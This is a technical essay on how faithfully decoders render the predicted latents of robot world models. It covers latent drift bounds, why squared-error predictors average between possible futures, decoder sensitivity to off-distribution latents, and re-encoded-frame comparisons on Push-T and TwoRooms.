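# How faithfully decoders render the imagined latents of world models

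## What a world model's decoder is trained on and what it is asked to draw

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to try out actions before taking them. Many of these models predict latents instead of images. A latent is a list of numbers that summarises a camera image using far less data.

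People cannot read a latent, so researchers often add a decoder, a network that turns latents into pictures. The decoder usually learns from latents computed from real images, but people most want it to draw predicted futures that no camera has recorded. A poor picture of such a future may come from a poor prediction or from a decoder given input unlike anything in its training. Either fault can also be present when the picture looks good.

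### Encoder, predictor and decoder

In Push-T, a standard simulated test, a robot shown as a blue dot must use images to push a T-shaped block across a flat surface into a target position. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe a world model as essentially two parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder computes a latent $z_t$ from the image $o_t$ at time $t$. The predictor estimates the next latent from a latent and an action $a_t$, which here is a small movement of the robot. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model of this kind, whose encoder reduces a 224 by 224 colour image, about 150,000 numbers, to a latent of 192 numbers.

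The encoder computes an *encoded latent* from a real image, and the predictor outputs a *rollout latent*, or imagined latent. Papers on the Dreamer family of agents, such as *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), use "posterior" for the encoded latent and "prior" for the rollout latent.

LeWorldModel's predictor learns by *teacher forcing*. At each step of a recorded clip it receives the encoded latent of the real frame, and the loss measures how far its output lies from the encoded latent of the next frame:

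$$\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

During planning the next frame does not exist yet. The model encodes the current image once and from then on works from its own output:

$$\hat z_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

This is a *free-running rollout*, and small errors can accumulate along it. LeWorldModel trains on clips of four frames and plans five steps ahead, with each step covering five timesteps of the environment. Some developers also train the predictor on its own outputs. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trains its robot-control model with both teacher forcing and a rollout loss, which is computed by feeding the predictor's output back in as its next input. Such training changes the predictor but not how the decoder is trained.

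The decoder computes an image $\hat o_t = \mathrm{dec}(z_t)$, called the *render*, from a latent $z_t$. The planning loop above doesn't use the render, because LeWorldModel compares the predicted final latent with the encoded latent of a goal image.

### Which latents a decoder learns from

Some decoders learn together with the rest of the model. DreamerV3, the third agent in the Dreamer family, is the best-known case. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained its encoder, predictor and decoder at once, and the error in the reconstructed image helps to shape the latents themselves. The decoder's input has two components: a memory $h_t$, which the model computes from past latents and actions, and the current latent $z_t$. Its loss is

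$$-\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the real frame and $q$ is the encoder's distribution. So in training, every latent that reaches the decoder comes from an encoder that had the frame in hand. In imagination the latent comes from the predictor's distribution $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, which has no access to the frame.

Two further losses in DreamerV3 narrow that gap. One moves the predictor's distribution towards the encoder's, and the other, at a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder's towards the predictor's. Both stop having an effect once the divergence between the two distributions falls below one nat (about 1.44 bits), so training can leave a small mismatch at every step. They also compare the distributions one step ahead, from a memory built on encoded latents. After 45 free-running steps the memory depends on predictions, a case these losses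 do not directly cover.

A *post-hoc decoder* comes later, after the world model has stopped changing, and serves only to make latents visible. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, marked theirs "optional for visualization". Their encoder is DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that they kept frozen; it turns each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches with 384 numbers apiece. The predictor learns by teacher forcing on those patches. The decoder learns separately, with the loss

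$$\lVert \mathrm{dec}(z_t) - o_t \rVert^2, \qquad z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t).$$

That formula does not include the predictor. The decoder is trained only on latents encoded from recorded frames, so the loss does not constrain its output for any other latent.

Zhou and colleagues gave two reasons for the separation: the decoder cannot disturb planning, and the planner saves the compute needed to produce images. On Push-T, they also tried letting the decoder's image error train the predictor. The planner succeeded in 92% of trials without that error signal and in 80% with it. If the comparison used the same 50 start and goal pairs as their main Push-T test, the gap is six trials on one task, which is weak evidence that image losses harm planning. The comparison also doesn't show how such training affects the renders, and it doesn't address the separate question of whether a decoder should itself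 learn from rollouts.

LeWorldModel's decoder is also post-hoc. It builds a full image from the 192 numbers of a single latent, and Maes and colleagues used it only for diagnosis. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) similarly pairs a frozen video encoder with a decoder meant for inspecting predictions and computing image-similarity scores. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) separately trains a decoder for versions of Dreamer that learn without reconstructing images, and blocks the decoder's gradients so that the image error cannot alter the latents.

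Dreamer 4 falls between the two kinds. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained an encoder and decoder together on video, then froze both and trained a predictor on the resulting latents. In the first stage, they hid a random 0 to 90% of each image from the encoder, so the decoder learned from latents of partly hidden frames as well as whole ones. They found that this masking made the predictor's generated videos more spatially consistent. The latents the decoder trained on were more varied than DINO-WM's, but they all still came from the encoder. *CausalDreamer* (2026) builds on a 350-million-parameter model trained in the same order.

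Joint training forces latents to carry enough detail for a reconstruction, whereas a post-hoc decoder has to work with whatever the encoder kept. The two kinds of decoder differ much less in which latents they receive during training, since both receive encoded latents in all the designs whose losses appear above.

### What the decoder then has to render

The easiest new input for the decoder is a one-step prediction. When the robot nudges the block, the predictor starts from the encoded latent of the last real frame. Its output should be close to the encoded latent of the next frame, because teacher forcing trained it to do that.

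Long rollouts go further from the training data. Hafner and colleagues give DreamerV3 five real frames and the full list of actions, then show its renders of the next 45 frames. *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a study of robot arms, starts from a single real frame and gives the model no others.

A planner also selects among the futures it imagines. For each plan on Push-T, LeWorldModel's planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted endpoints lie nearest the goal, and samples again around those. It runs up to 30 rounds, which makes as many as 9,000 imagined futures per plan. The search favors sequences that would bring the block to the target, but also sequences that are wrongly predicted to do so. This may explain a result from the stable-worldmodel tests, in which TD-MPC2, a planning agent normally trained while it acts, succeeded in only 12% of Push-T trials when it had to learn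 from fixed recordings. Maes and colleagues conjecture that it generated unfamiliar actions that caused prediction errors.

In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a high-level planner searches for a good route to the final goal, and the first latent on that route becomes the subgoal for a second, short-range planner. A decoder trained on encoded frames from a robot dataset renders the subgoal for human readers. To keep the planner near actions the predictor was trained on, the method restricts the search to the middle 96% of the range of each high-level action variable seen in training. This restriction applies to the actions and does not guarantee that the resulting latent resembles those the decoder was trained on.

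Finally, researchers edit latents by hand, which gives the decoder latents that neither the encoder nor the predictor produced. For example, they might fit a linear probe, a simple regression that estimates a physical quantity from a latent, to the angle of the T-shaped block. They could then shift a latent along the direction the probe found and decode the result to check whether the block turns.

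### Why people look at the renders

Debugging is the most obvious reason to decode imagined latents. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran a Dreamer agent on four physical robots. They noted that its decoder allows "human inspection of model predictions", although the agent does not need the decoder while learning behaviour from latent rollouts. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), in an example close to the one used here, uses a separately trained decoder to turn a block-pushing robot's latent plans into paths on a plane. In those paths, the block stays still until the robot touches it. According to the paper, such displays can help practitioners find which part of an agent needs more training.

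Papers also use renders as evidence. DREAMSTEER shows imagined rollouts in which a robot arm toggles a light switch and the light changes, and infers from them that the model has absorbed commonsense patterns of interaction. Zhou and colleagues scored decoded rollouts with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference between images, and reported 0.007 on Push-T against 0.039 for the best alternative. Such a score combines the predictor's error with the decoder's.

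Errors in a render matter most when the render is used to approve an action. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a system for a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. A DINO-WM model predicts the outcome of each candidate plan, a decoder renders it, and a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) rejects plans that look dangerous. If no plan looks safe, the system can call a human. In one of their examples, the render left out an unfamiliar cooking pot in the robot's way, and the vision-language model chose an unsafe plan.

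### Two senses of fidelity and four cases

A render is *faithful to the latent* if it shows what the latent represents, whether or not the prediction came true. It is *accurate about the world* if it matches what happened. If the model wrongly predicts that the block will slide left, a render of the block on the left is faithful but inaccurate.

LeWorldModel's results on a second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, show why the distinction matters. The renders kept the scene's layout and the cube's movement but lost the gripper's orientation over longer rollouts. Maes and colleagues also fitted two probes to the encoded latents. The better one recovered the gripper's position almost perfectly (correlation 0.998) but its rotation poorly (0.213). The latents held little information about the gripper's angle, so a render that leaves it vague is arguably faithful. A crisp angle would have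 been worse in one respect, because the detail would have come mostly from the decoder.

It is hard to judge how faithfully a decoder renders a latent that is unlike those it was trained on. In this report, a latent is *familiar* if it is close to those the decoder was trained on. Four cases cover most of what a viewer may be looking at.

| Case | The latent | What the render might look like in the pushing task |
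|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | Close to the decoder's training latents; the prediction comes true | The dot touches the stem of the T, which has turned slightly clockwise. The real frame shows the same. |
| Familiar and wrong | Close to the training latents; the prediction fails | A sharp T sits on the target. In reality the robot slid past and the T never moved. |
| Unfamiliar, drawn badly | Far from the training latents | The T has smeared into a grey patch, with a second, fainter bar beside it. |
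| Unfamiliar, drawn cleanly | Far from the training latents | A sharp T sits near the target, although the latent matches no arrangement of robot and block that the decoder learned to render. |

LeWorldModel's Push-T rollouts look like the first case, since the rendered robot and block closely track the real ones. The kitchen experiments of Chen and colleagues may include the other three. Objects absent from the world model's training warped and dissolved over successive frames, which is how the third case looks to a viewer. In another rollout, the arm seemed to pick up a green pepper, although the plan would have failed in reality. This could be the second case or the fourth, and the picture alone can't show which. Chen and colleagues blame the predictor for the distortions, and they had tuned their decoder on images from the test kitchen, which makes a familiar but wrong latent more plausible.

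Comparing the render with the true frame does not fully settle the question either. The comparison exposes a failed prediction but doesn't show whether the error came from the latent or the decoding. A clean render of an unfamiliar latent may also be accurate either because the decoder generalised well or because it fell back on a common arrangement of the block that happened to be the real one. Telling the second case from the fourth takes evidence about the latent as well as the image.

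## Theory: how predicted latents drift and what a decoder does with them

For a decoder to render an unfamiliar latent cleanly, the rollout must leave the region the decoder was trained on, and the decoder must still produce an ordinary picture. Theory can explain how each happens, but measuring how often they happen together takes experiments.

### How far a rollout can drift

Latent drift after $k$ steps is the distance $\delta_k = \lVert \hat z_k - z_k \rVert$ between the rollout latent and the encoded latent of the true frame. At every step, the predictor adds a new error, and the old error grows or shrinks as the scene moves on. Suppose the new error never exceeds $e$, and the true dynamics $f$, which take the encoded latent of one frame to that of the next, never multiply the distance between two latents by more than $L$, a *Lipschitz constant*. $L$ is above 1 if small differences can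 grow, as when the robot strikes the T-shaped block near a corner and a tiny offset determines which way the block turns.

Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, derive a bound on the drift by bringing in $f(\hat z_k, a_k)$, the latent that the true dynamics would produce from the rollout latent:

$$\delta_{k+1} \le \lVert \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_k, a_k) - f(\hat z_k, a_k) \rVert + \lVert f(\hat z_k, a_k) - f(z_k, a_k) \rVert \le e + L\,\delta_k .$$

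The rollout starts from an encoded latent, so $\delta_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality $k$ times gives

$$\delta_k \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $ke$ when $L = 1$. The table works this out for a one-step error of 0.01. The values of $e$ and $L$ are illustrative. Five steps is the planning horizon of LeWorldModel, and 45 is the length of DreamerV3's free-running videos.

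| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 7.19 |

Over five steps the three columns hardly differ. By step 45 the largest bound is about 70 times the smallest, although the one-step error is the same in all three columns. When $L$ is below 1, the bound levels off at $e/(1-L)$, which is 0.1 in the first column. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the same bound with an extra term, $L^k \delta_0$, for a rollout that starts from a slightly wrong latent. With $L = 1.1$, a starting error of 0.01 adds almost 0.07 to the bound after 20 steps.

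The approach predates today's latent world models. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounded the distance between predicted and true state distributions in a similar way. Such bounds describe a worst case, and typical errors can be far smaller. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound on the error in an agent's predicted total reward. The bound held in all 525 small artificial problems tested, but in the median case it was about 65 times larger than the actual error.

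A model's design can also limit the growth. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts the change in a robot's physical state. Just before the final weights $W$, the model applies layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's $m$ outputs to a fixed length of $\sqrt m$. No step can then be longer than $\sqrt m\,\lVert W \rVert$, so the distance the predicted state moves grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Without the normalisation, predicted states for a simulated running robot blew up within about ten steps. But the cap limits only how far the prediction moves, so a rollout can stay well within it and still be wrong.

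The bound also assumes that the limit $e$ holds at every latent the rollout visits, which tends to be false for long rollouts. Developers usually measure one-step error on recorded frames instead. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces $e$ with the limit $e_0 + c\,r(z)$, which grows with the distance $r(z)$ between a latent $z$ and the data. A rollout that has left the data then makes larger errors, which can carry it further away. In the paper's planning experiments, success varied by fourteen percentage points between training runs that differed only in their random seed, and one-step error on held-out data did not explain the variation.

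A more basic difficulty is that $f(\hat z_k, a_k)$ may have no natural value. The true dynamics connect real scenes, so a rollout latent that doesn't correspond to any scene has no true next frame. Song and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that $f$ is defined on the whole latent space. Another option is to replace $f(\hat z_k, a_k)$ with $\mathrm{pred}(z_k, a_k)$. The formula stays the same and $e$ then has to hold only at encoded latents, but $L$ becomes a property of the predictor and depends partly on how it behaves on latents that it never received under teacher forcing.

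### Another scene or no scene

Even a tight bound would limit only the size of the drift, not its direction. Under such a bound, the latent that the decoder receives could still lie anywhere in a ball around the true one.

A latent is *encodable* if the encoder would output it for some real frame of the environment. An encodable latent represents a scene, even if nobody recorded a similar one for the decoder to train on. A predicted latent that drifts *along* the set of encodable latents ends up representing a different scene, for example one with the block a centimetre too far left, while one that drifts *away* from the set no longer represents any scene.

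In Push-T with a fixed camera and target, a frame depends on five numbers: two coordinates for the robot, two for the block, and the block's angle. LeWorldModel encodes each frame as 192 numbers, so its encoded latents occupy a surface of at most five dimensions in a 192-dimensional space. From a typical point on that surface, at most five independent directions lead to other scenes, and at least 187 lead off the surface. If prediction errors pointed in random directions, about 97% of their squared length would lie off the surface. The share is probably much smaller for real errors, because the predictor learned to output encoded latents, but it can't be determined from the distance $\delta_k$ alone.

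*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) reports drift on 64 held-out trajectories as a multiple of the average distance between the encoded latents of two unrelated states. The drift rose and levelled off near 1, which the paper interprets as rollouts moving far off the distribution of encoded latents. That may be right, but the distance alone doesn't establish it, because a rollout that ended at an ordinary latent for an unrelated state would also have a drift of about 1.

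Another method reads a physical quantity from the rollout with a probe fitted to encoded latents. *LeHami* (2026), a study of world models for simple mechanical systems, uses a standard identity to split the squared error of such readings:

$$\text{error} = (\text{difference in means})^2 + (\hat\sigma - r\sigma)^2 + (1 - r^2)\,\sigma^2 .$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the spreads of the predicted and true values, and $r$ is the correlation between those values. The middle term measures error in amplitude, including readings that vary too little, and the last term measures lost correlation.

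The two kinds of failure appeared in different systems. On a pendulum, after 30 steps, 98% of LeWorldModel's error came from lost correlation, and its readings kept about the true spread. Drift along the set would look like this, with the pendulum swinging normally but at the wrong moment. On a mass attached to a spring, two predictors without built-in physics gave readings that tracked the truth closely (correlations of 0.95 and 0.98) but varied too little, and amplitude accounted for 79% and 83% of their position error. Readings that shrink towards the middle are harder to interpret because they could come from a valid latent for a smaller oscillation or from a latent that has left the set.

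The direction of drift within the set matters too. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) examines models of systems that conserve some quantity, such as energy in a frictionless pendulum. The study recovered a conserved quantity from the latents and found that it stayed nearly constant while the model received observations but drifted once the model ran freely. Nudging each rollout back towards the starting value lowered pixel error over 50 steps by about 3%. The same procedure with random constraints of matched norm raised the error by a median of 54%, and only 7 of 60 random constraints reduced it. A pendulum with slightly too much energy still looks like an ordinary pendulum, so this drift could be hard to see in any single render.

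### Why averaging leads away from real scenes

Squared-error training can itself push a predictor off the encodable set. Suppose the next latent is uncertain, given what the model knows. It might depend on a hidden object, or on a contact too fine for the camera to resolve. Call the possible next latents $Z$ and their average $\bar Z$. For any single prediction $\hat z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat z - Z \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat z - \bar Z \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Z - \bar Z \rVert^2 .$$

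The predictor can reduce only the first term on the right, and it does so best by outputting the average. In probabilistic terms, *VJEPA* (2026) describes this kind of training as equivalent to fitting a bell curve of fixed width and reporting its centre. Using absolute error instead does not reliably prevent averaging. Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026) show in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* that when two futures are equally likely, their midpoint is still among the predictions that minimize absolute error.

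Whether the average is encodable depends on the shape of the set. If the encoder represented the block's position along a straight line, the average of "left" and "right" would be a valid latent for a block in the middle. A decoder could render it, even though the prediction would be wrong. If the set is curved, the average generally falls outside it. Even an average that can be drawn may be a bad prediction. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side, where the mean route runs through the obstacle. A predictor that outputs a single bell curve can still put much of its probability between the two routes. Averaging can also erase a rare but important outcome, such as a crash, that a model with several separate predictions could keep.

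Porcher and colleagues tested averaging in a world where they could list every possible future. A red square and a blue ball move in a box, and an object that hits a wall either bounces normally or reverses its velocity, with equal chances. Each model predicted 16 frames, and a separate network read the objects' coordinates from the predicted latents. The average distance from a prediction to the nearest valid future was 15.7 for a model that outputs a single future and 4.35 for one of the same architecture that samples futures. For true latents it was 1.01, which is roughly the error of the network that reads the coordinates.

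Sampling alone was not enough, since an earlier sampling model scored 14.5. The coordinate reader is also a kind of decoder, so some of the 15.7 may come from how it handles latents that match no scene. Still, the comparison between matched architectures is good evidence that single-valued predictors predict latents that fall between possible futures.

### A worked illustration on a circle

In a hypothetical example, an object sits on a circular track, and the encoder maps its angle $\theta$ to the latent $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Every latent the encoder can produce therefore lies on the unit circle. The object will move to either +60 or −60 degrees with equal probability, so the two possible latents are $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ and $(0.5,\ {-0.87})$.

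Their average is $(0.5,\ 0)$, halfway between the centre and the edge. Its expected squared error is 0.75. Picking one of the two futures would give 1.5, because the guess is either exactly right or off by a squared distance of 3. The best encodable guess is $(1, 0)$, an object at 0 degrees, with an error of 1. The average therefore has the lowest expected error, even though no scene produces that latent.

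The image depends on the decoder. A decoder that uses only the latent's direction from the centre draws a sharp object at 0 degrees, where neither future puts it. A decoder whose output varies linearly along the straight line between the two futures would draw two half-strength copies of the object, at +60 and −60 degrees.

The ghosts look like a more faithful rendering, but they depend on the decoder happening to be linear along the line between the latents for ±60 degrees. The point $(0.5, 0)$ also lies three quarters of the way from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. If the decoder were linear along that line instead, it would draw a strong object at 0 degrees and a faint one at 180. The latent is the correct average for both an even split between ±60 degrees and a 75:25 split between 0 and 180 degrees, so a decoder cannot recover the split from the latent alone.

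### How a decoder turns drift into pixels

For small drift $d$, calculus gives a good approximation to the decoder $D$:

$$D(z + d) \approx D(z) + J d .$$

$J$ is the decoder's Jacobian at $z$, a table of how fast each pixel changes as each number in the latent changes. *Directional Pullback Regularization for Long-Horizon Rollout of Latent World Models* (Mishra, Moradipari and Ammar, 2026) uses this expansion for a driving model whose decoder outputs a car's position, heading and speed. The paper shows that if $J$ changes at a rate of at most $M$, the approximation error is at most $\tfrac12 M \lVert d \rVert^2$. Doubling the drift can therefore quadruple the error.

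The *gain* in a direction is the squared change in the image per unit of squared change in the latent. Averaged over many small errors, the change in the image is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J d \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(J^\top J\, C), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[d\,d^\top],$$

where $C$ records which directions the errors favour. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) derives a relation of this form for image generators and draws the practical conclusion that two models with equally accurate latents can have quite different pixel errors.

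Drift is hard to see in the decoded picture when the decoder has low gain along it. In the circle example, the decoder that uses only the latent's direction has zero gain towards the centre, so it draws the same picture for $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0)$, although they are 0.5 apart. A drift of equal length that stayed on the circle would move the drawn object by 29 degrees.

High gain, by contrast, can turn a small error into a visible artefact. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy decoder whose response to directions away from the data can be adjusted. In a 128-dimensional latent space, increasing that response made small deviations add up to severe output errors. More dimensions make the problem worse because a latent can leave the data in more directions.

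Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Information Is Not Implementation*, measured gain in real decoders. They nudged the latents of 250 photographs by 1% of their typical size and recorded how much the decoded image changed. For a decoder trained on clean latents from DINOv2-B, a larger relative of the encoder in DINO-WM, the gain was 51 times higher in the directions where encoded latents vary least than in those where they vary most. Gain is a squared measure, so a nudge of equal length changed the image about seven times as much. The gain ratio was 42 for a decoder built on the image encoder SigLIP2-B. For one built on MAE-B it was 0.43, meaning that decoder was less sensitive in the directions where latents vary least. Whether a departure from the usual latents produces a noticeable artefact evidently depends on the model.

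The same study found a real counterpart to the circle. The final layer of these encoders gives every patch's vector the same length, so all encoded patches lie on a sphere, and the average of two different patches falls inside it. Across six decoders, the gain for a change in length was 3 to 25 times lower than for a change along the sphere's surface. The loss of length from averaging is therefore relatively hard to see in those decoders' renders. It is seldom the only effect, because real patches cover only part of the sphere and an average can also point in a direction that no real patch has. A decoder may respond strongly to that change in direction.

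These measurements come from still photographs and very small perturbations. Drift as large as the distance between unrelated states is far outside the range where the expansion is reliable. Gain also measures how much pixels change, regardless of what they show. For example, losing track of the small blue dot in Push-T may change few pixels but still ruin a plan.

### Why training on encoded latents doesn't settle the matter

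It would be natural to expect a well-trained decoder to behave sensibly just outside its training data. Many do, but the reconstruction loss doesn't require it. Take any decoder $D$ for the circle and define a second one,

$$D'(z) = D(z) + (1 - \lVert z \rVert^2)\,h,$$

where $h$ is any image at all. On the circle the added term is zero, so the two decoders have identical outputs and identical training loss. At $(0.5, 0)$ the second decoder adds three quarters of $h$ to the picture. If $h$ contains a second object, that object appears in the render.

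The two decoders' Jacobians differ even on the circle. Their gains agree along the circle because real images determine how the picture must change as the object moves. In the radial direction, the Jacobians differ by $2h$, and the training images don't constrain $h$. Recording more scenes wouldn't constrain it either, since each one adds another point on the same circle.

Chen and Zhou make the same argument for decoders trained only on clean latents. You et al. prove the matching result for predictors, which is that a model can have zero error on all its data and an arbitrarily large error anywhere else.

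For latents outside the training data, the decoder's output depends on the network's architecture and training procedure. These tend to favour smooth functions, which suggests moderate behaviour close to the data but doesn't determine which image the decoder will produce. Some developers train decoders on latents with added noise, which requires choosing a target image for the region around each original latent.

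### What a correct render would be

We can judge whether a render of an encodable latent is faithful by comparing it with the scene that the latent encodes. No scene encodes to $(0.5, 0)$, so we need a different standard for its render.

One candidate is the scene at the closest point on the encodable set, which here is an object at 0 degrees. Drawing that scene always gives an ordinary picture, and it is probably what most viewers want when the latent has strayed only slightly. Further from the set, the choice can become arbitrary. If the two futures were at +90 and −90 degrees, their average would be the centre of the circle, which is equally near every scene.

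The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose another encoder stores the same information but halves the second number, so the circle becomes an ellipse. The average of the two futures at ±60 degrees is still $(0.5, 0)$, but the nearest scenes are now at about ±48 degrees.

Returning a latent to where the encoder would have put it does not always give the most realistic images. Chen and Zhou cite an experiment with an image generator whose encoded latents have a length of about 27.7. Rescaling the generated latents to that length gave an FID score of 7.79, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. Rescaling them to about 45, a length the encoder never produces, gave a better score of 6.77. Because FID compares whole sets of images, the result is little evidence of whether any single render was faithful.

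A second candidate standard is that the picture should match whatever the rest of the system reads from the latent. For a planner like LeWorldModel's, that is the distance to the goal latent. Suppose the goal is an object at 0 degrees, with latent $(1, 0)$, and the predicted latent is 0.5 away from it. Scenes at that distance have the object 29 degrees to either side of the goal, so a faithful picture by this standard shows it there. The nearest-scene standard puts the object exactly on the goal. In either possible future, the object actually ends up 60 degrees from the goal, at a latent distance of 1.

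The planner's reading can lead to a bad choice. Suppose another plan would certainly bring the object to 45 degrees, a distance of 0.77 from the goal. The planner rejects it in favour of the uncertain plan, whose predicted distance is 0.5, and the object lands further from the goal than it needed to. You et al. call a plan that looks best in prediction but is bad in reality a *hole*. They prove that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the lowest available by at most twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the candidates. By the identity used earlier, the expected squared distance from the futures to any fixed goal equals the squared distance from their average plus the spread of the futures. A planner that scores only the average leaves out the spread, so it always makes uncertain plans look better than they are.

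The planner's reading also changes with the goal. For an object wanted at 180 degrees, the latent $(0.5, 0)$ is 1.5 away, the same as a scene with the object at 83 degrees. No single picture matches both readings. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) bounds how far prediction error can distort a score of this type, and the algebra in its proof shows why the decoder and planner can respond so differently to one error. The change in squared distance from a goal $g$ is

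$$\lVert \hat z - g \rVert^2 - \lVert z - g \rVert^2 = (\hat z - z)^\top (\hat z + z - 2g).$$

Only the component of the drift along $\hat z + z - 2g$ affects the score. The directions to which the decoder is sensitive are determined by $J$ and need not be related to the goal. Drift may therefore badly distort the picture without changing the plan's score, or the reverse.

Agents such as Dreamer complicate the second standard further because they feed latents to a policy, a network that chooses actions. The policy is trained on rollout latents, so it may respond consistently to latents that the decoder never received in training. A faithful render could then be any scene in which the policy would act the same way. But a policy might push left in thousands of different arrangements of the block, so its action wouldn't determine which arrangement the decoder should draw.

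Which standard to use depends on the purpose of the render. The nearest scene is a reasonable choice for showing what kind of scene the prediction resembles. But explaining why a planner chose an action requires showing what the planner computed from the latent, and a picture may be a poor way to do that. In the circle example, printing the planner's distance beside the nearest-scene render would at least reveal the conflict, since the object appears exactly on the goal even though the distance is 0.5.

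## Comparisons of decoded predictions with decoded real frames

The most direct way to check an imagined future is to decode it and compare the result with the frame the camera later recorded. The decoders in the studies below were trained only on encoded latents, unlike the one in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which was also trained on predicted latents. A mismatch doesn't show which part of the system caused it, so researchers have added reference images and measurements to help find the cause.

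### Actual, re-encoded and imagined frames

In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) built a controller that proposes 25 actions in five blocks of five, runs them through a frozen LeWorldModel predictor, and revises the plan three times. To see the predicted futures, they trained one decoder for Push-T and one for TwoRooms, in which an agent must pass through a doorway to reach a target. Neither decoder influenced the controller's actions.

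The figures have three rows. The top row shows the actual frames, the middle row shows the same frames after they have been encoded and decoded (the re-encoded control), and the bottom row shows the decoded rollout latents for the same moments. If the T-shaped block is blurred in both the middle and bottom rows, the blur is not evidence against the predictor.

The bottom row's usefulness depends on the decoder's quality. Bansal and colleagues compared each decoder's squared pixel error with that of a single average image. On TwoRooms episodes the decoder had not trained on, its error was 324 times lower. On Push-T, the error was 7.1 times lower when the test frames came from the same store as the training frames, and 3.7 times lower on 256 fresh frames. The second Push-T result is the better guide because the first test may have included near-duplicates of training frames. Bansal and colleagues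 advise using the Push-T renders to judge the block's position and rough shape, and not treating blur as evidence about the world model.

In their TwoRooms example, the re-encoded row matches the actual row throughout. The imagined agent moves correctly during the first block of actions and then stalls against the dividing wall, while the real agent passes through the doorway. The mean squared difference between the rollout latent and the encoded latent was 0.101 after the first block and at least 1.85 afterwards. The real episode still narrowly succeeded, with the agent stopping 15.5 pixels from the target, within the tolerance of 16.

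The stalled agent looks like a wrong prediction of an ordinary scene, an agent beside a wall, but the size of the drift doesn't confirm this. LeWorldModel's training pushes its latents towards a standard normal distribution, under which two unrelated latents would differ by 2 on this measure. If the TwoRooms latents follow that distribution, the later rollout latents were nearly as far from the true ones as the latents of unrelated frames, so they could have represented the wrong scene or no scene.

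Only the first block in this example was complete. The later blocks contained fewer than five real actions, and Bansal and colleagues padded them, so they warn that the later drift figures are not comparable with the first. The padding may also have affected the decoded picture. If it gave the predictor movements that the real agent did not make, the stall is partly an artefact. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a smooth predictor crosses walls when it should not, but this doesn't quite fit the example, because the imagined agent failed to cross where the real one could.

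On Push-T, the drift grew smoothly from 0.009 to 0.074 over the five blocks, and the imagined block stayed close to the real one, though the blurry decoder limits how closely anyone can compare the two.

Bansal and colleagues also decoded the imagined end of the plan after each revision. On TwoRooms, the predicted distance to the goal fell from 1.30 to 0.19, and the rendered agent moved towards the target. They take this as a sign that the revisions improve the plan. However, the result is weak evidence about the real outcome, because the controller learned to reduce that predicted distance. A latent close enough to the goal's latent will usually decode to something like the goal image, whether or not the actions would take the real agent there.

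### What the re-encoded frame leaves out

Bansal and colleagues argue that any difference between the actual and re-encoded frames is decoder error. This is roughly right, although the difference also includes detail that the encoder discarded. They also argue that only the remaining gap between the re-encoded and imagined frames is prediction error, which is too strong a claim.

Let $o$ be the true frame, $z$ its encoded latent, $\hat z$ the rollout latent and $D$ the decoder. Let $F(\hat z)$ be the picture that a perfectly faithful decoder would draw from the rollout latent. Then

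$$D(\hat z) - D(z) = [F(\hat z) - o] + [D(\hat z) - F(\hat z)] - [D(z) - o].$$

The left side is the gap between the imagined and re-encoded frames. The first bracket is the prediction error, expressed in pixels. The second is the decoder's error on the rollout latent, and the third is its error on the encoded latent. The re-encoded control measures the third bracket. The control removes the decoder's contribution only if the decoder makes the same error on both latents.

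That is a fair assumption when the latents are close together, but the control can fail completely when they are further apart. The two decoders in the circle example would give identical re-encoded frames but could draw very different pictures of an averaged prediction. For such a latent, even $F(\hat z)$ depends on what counts as a correct render.

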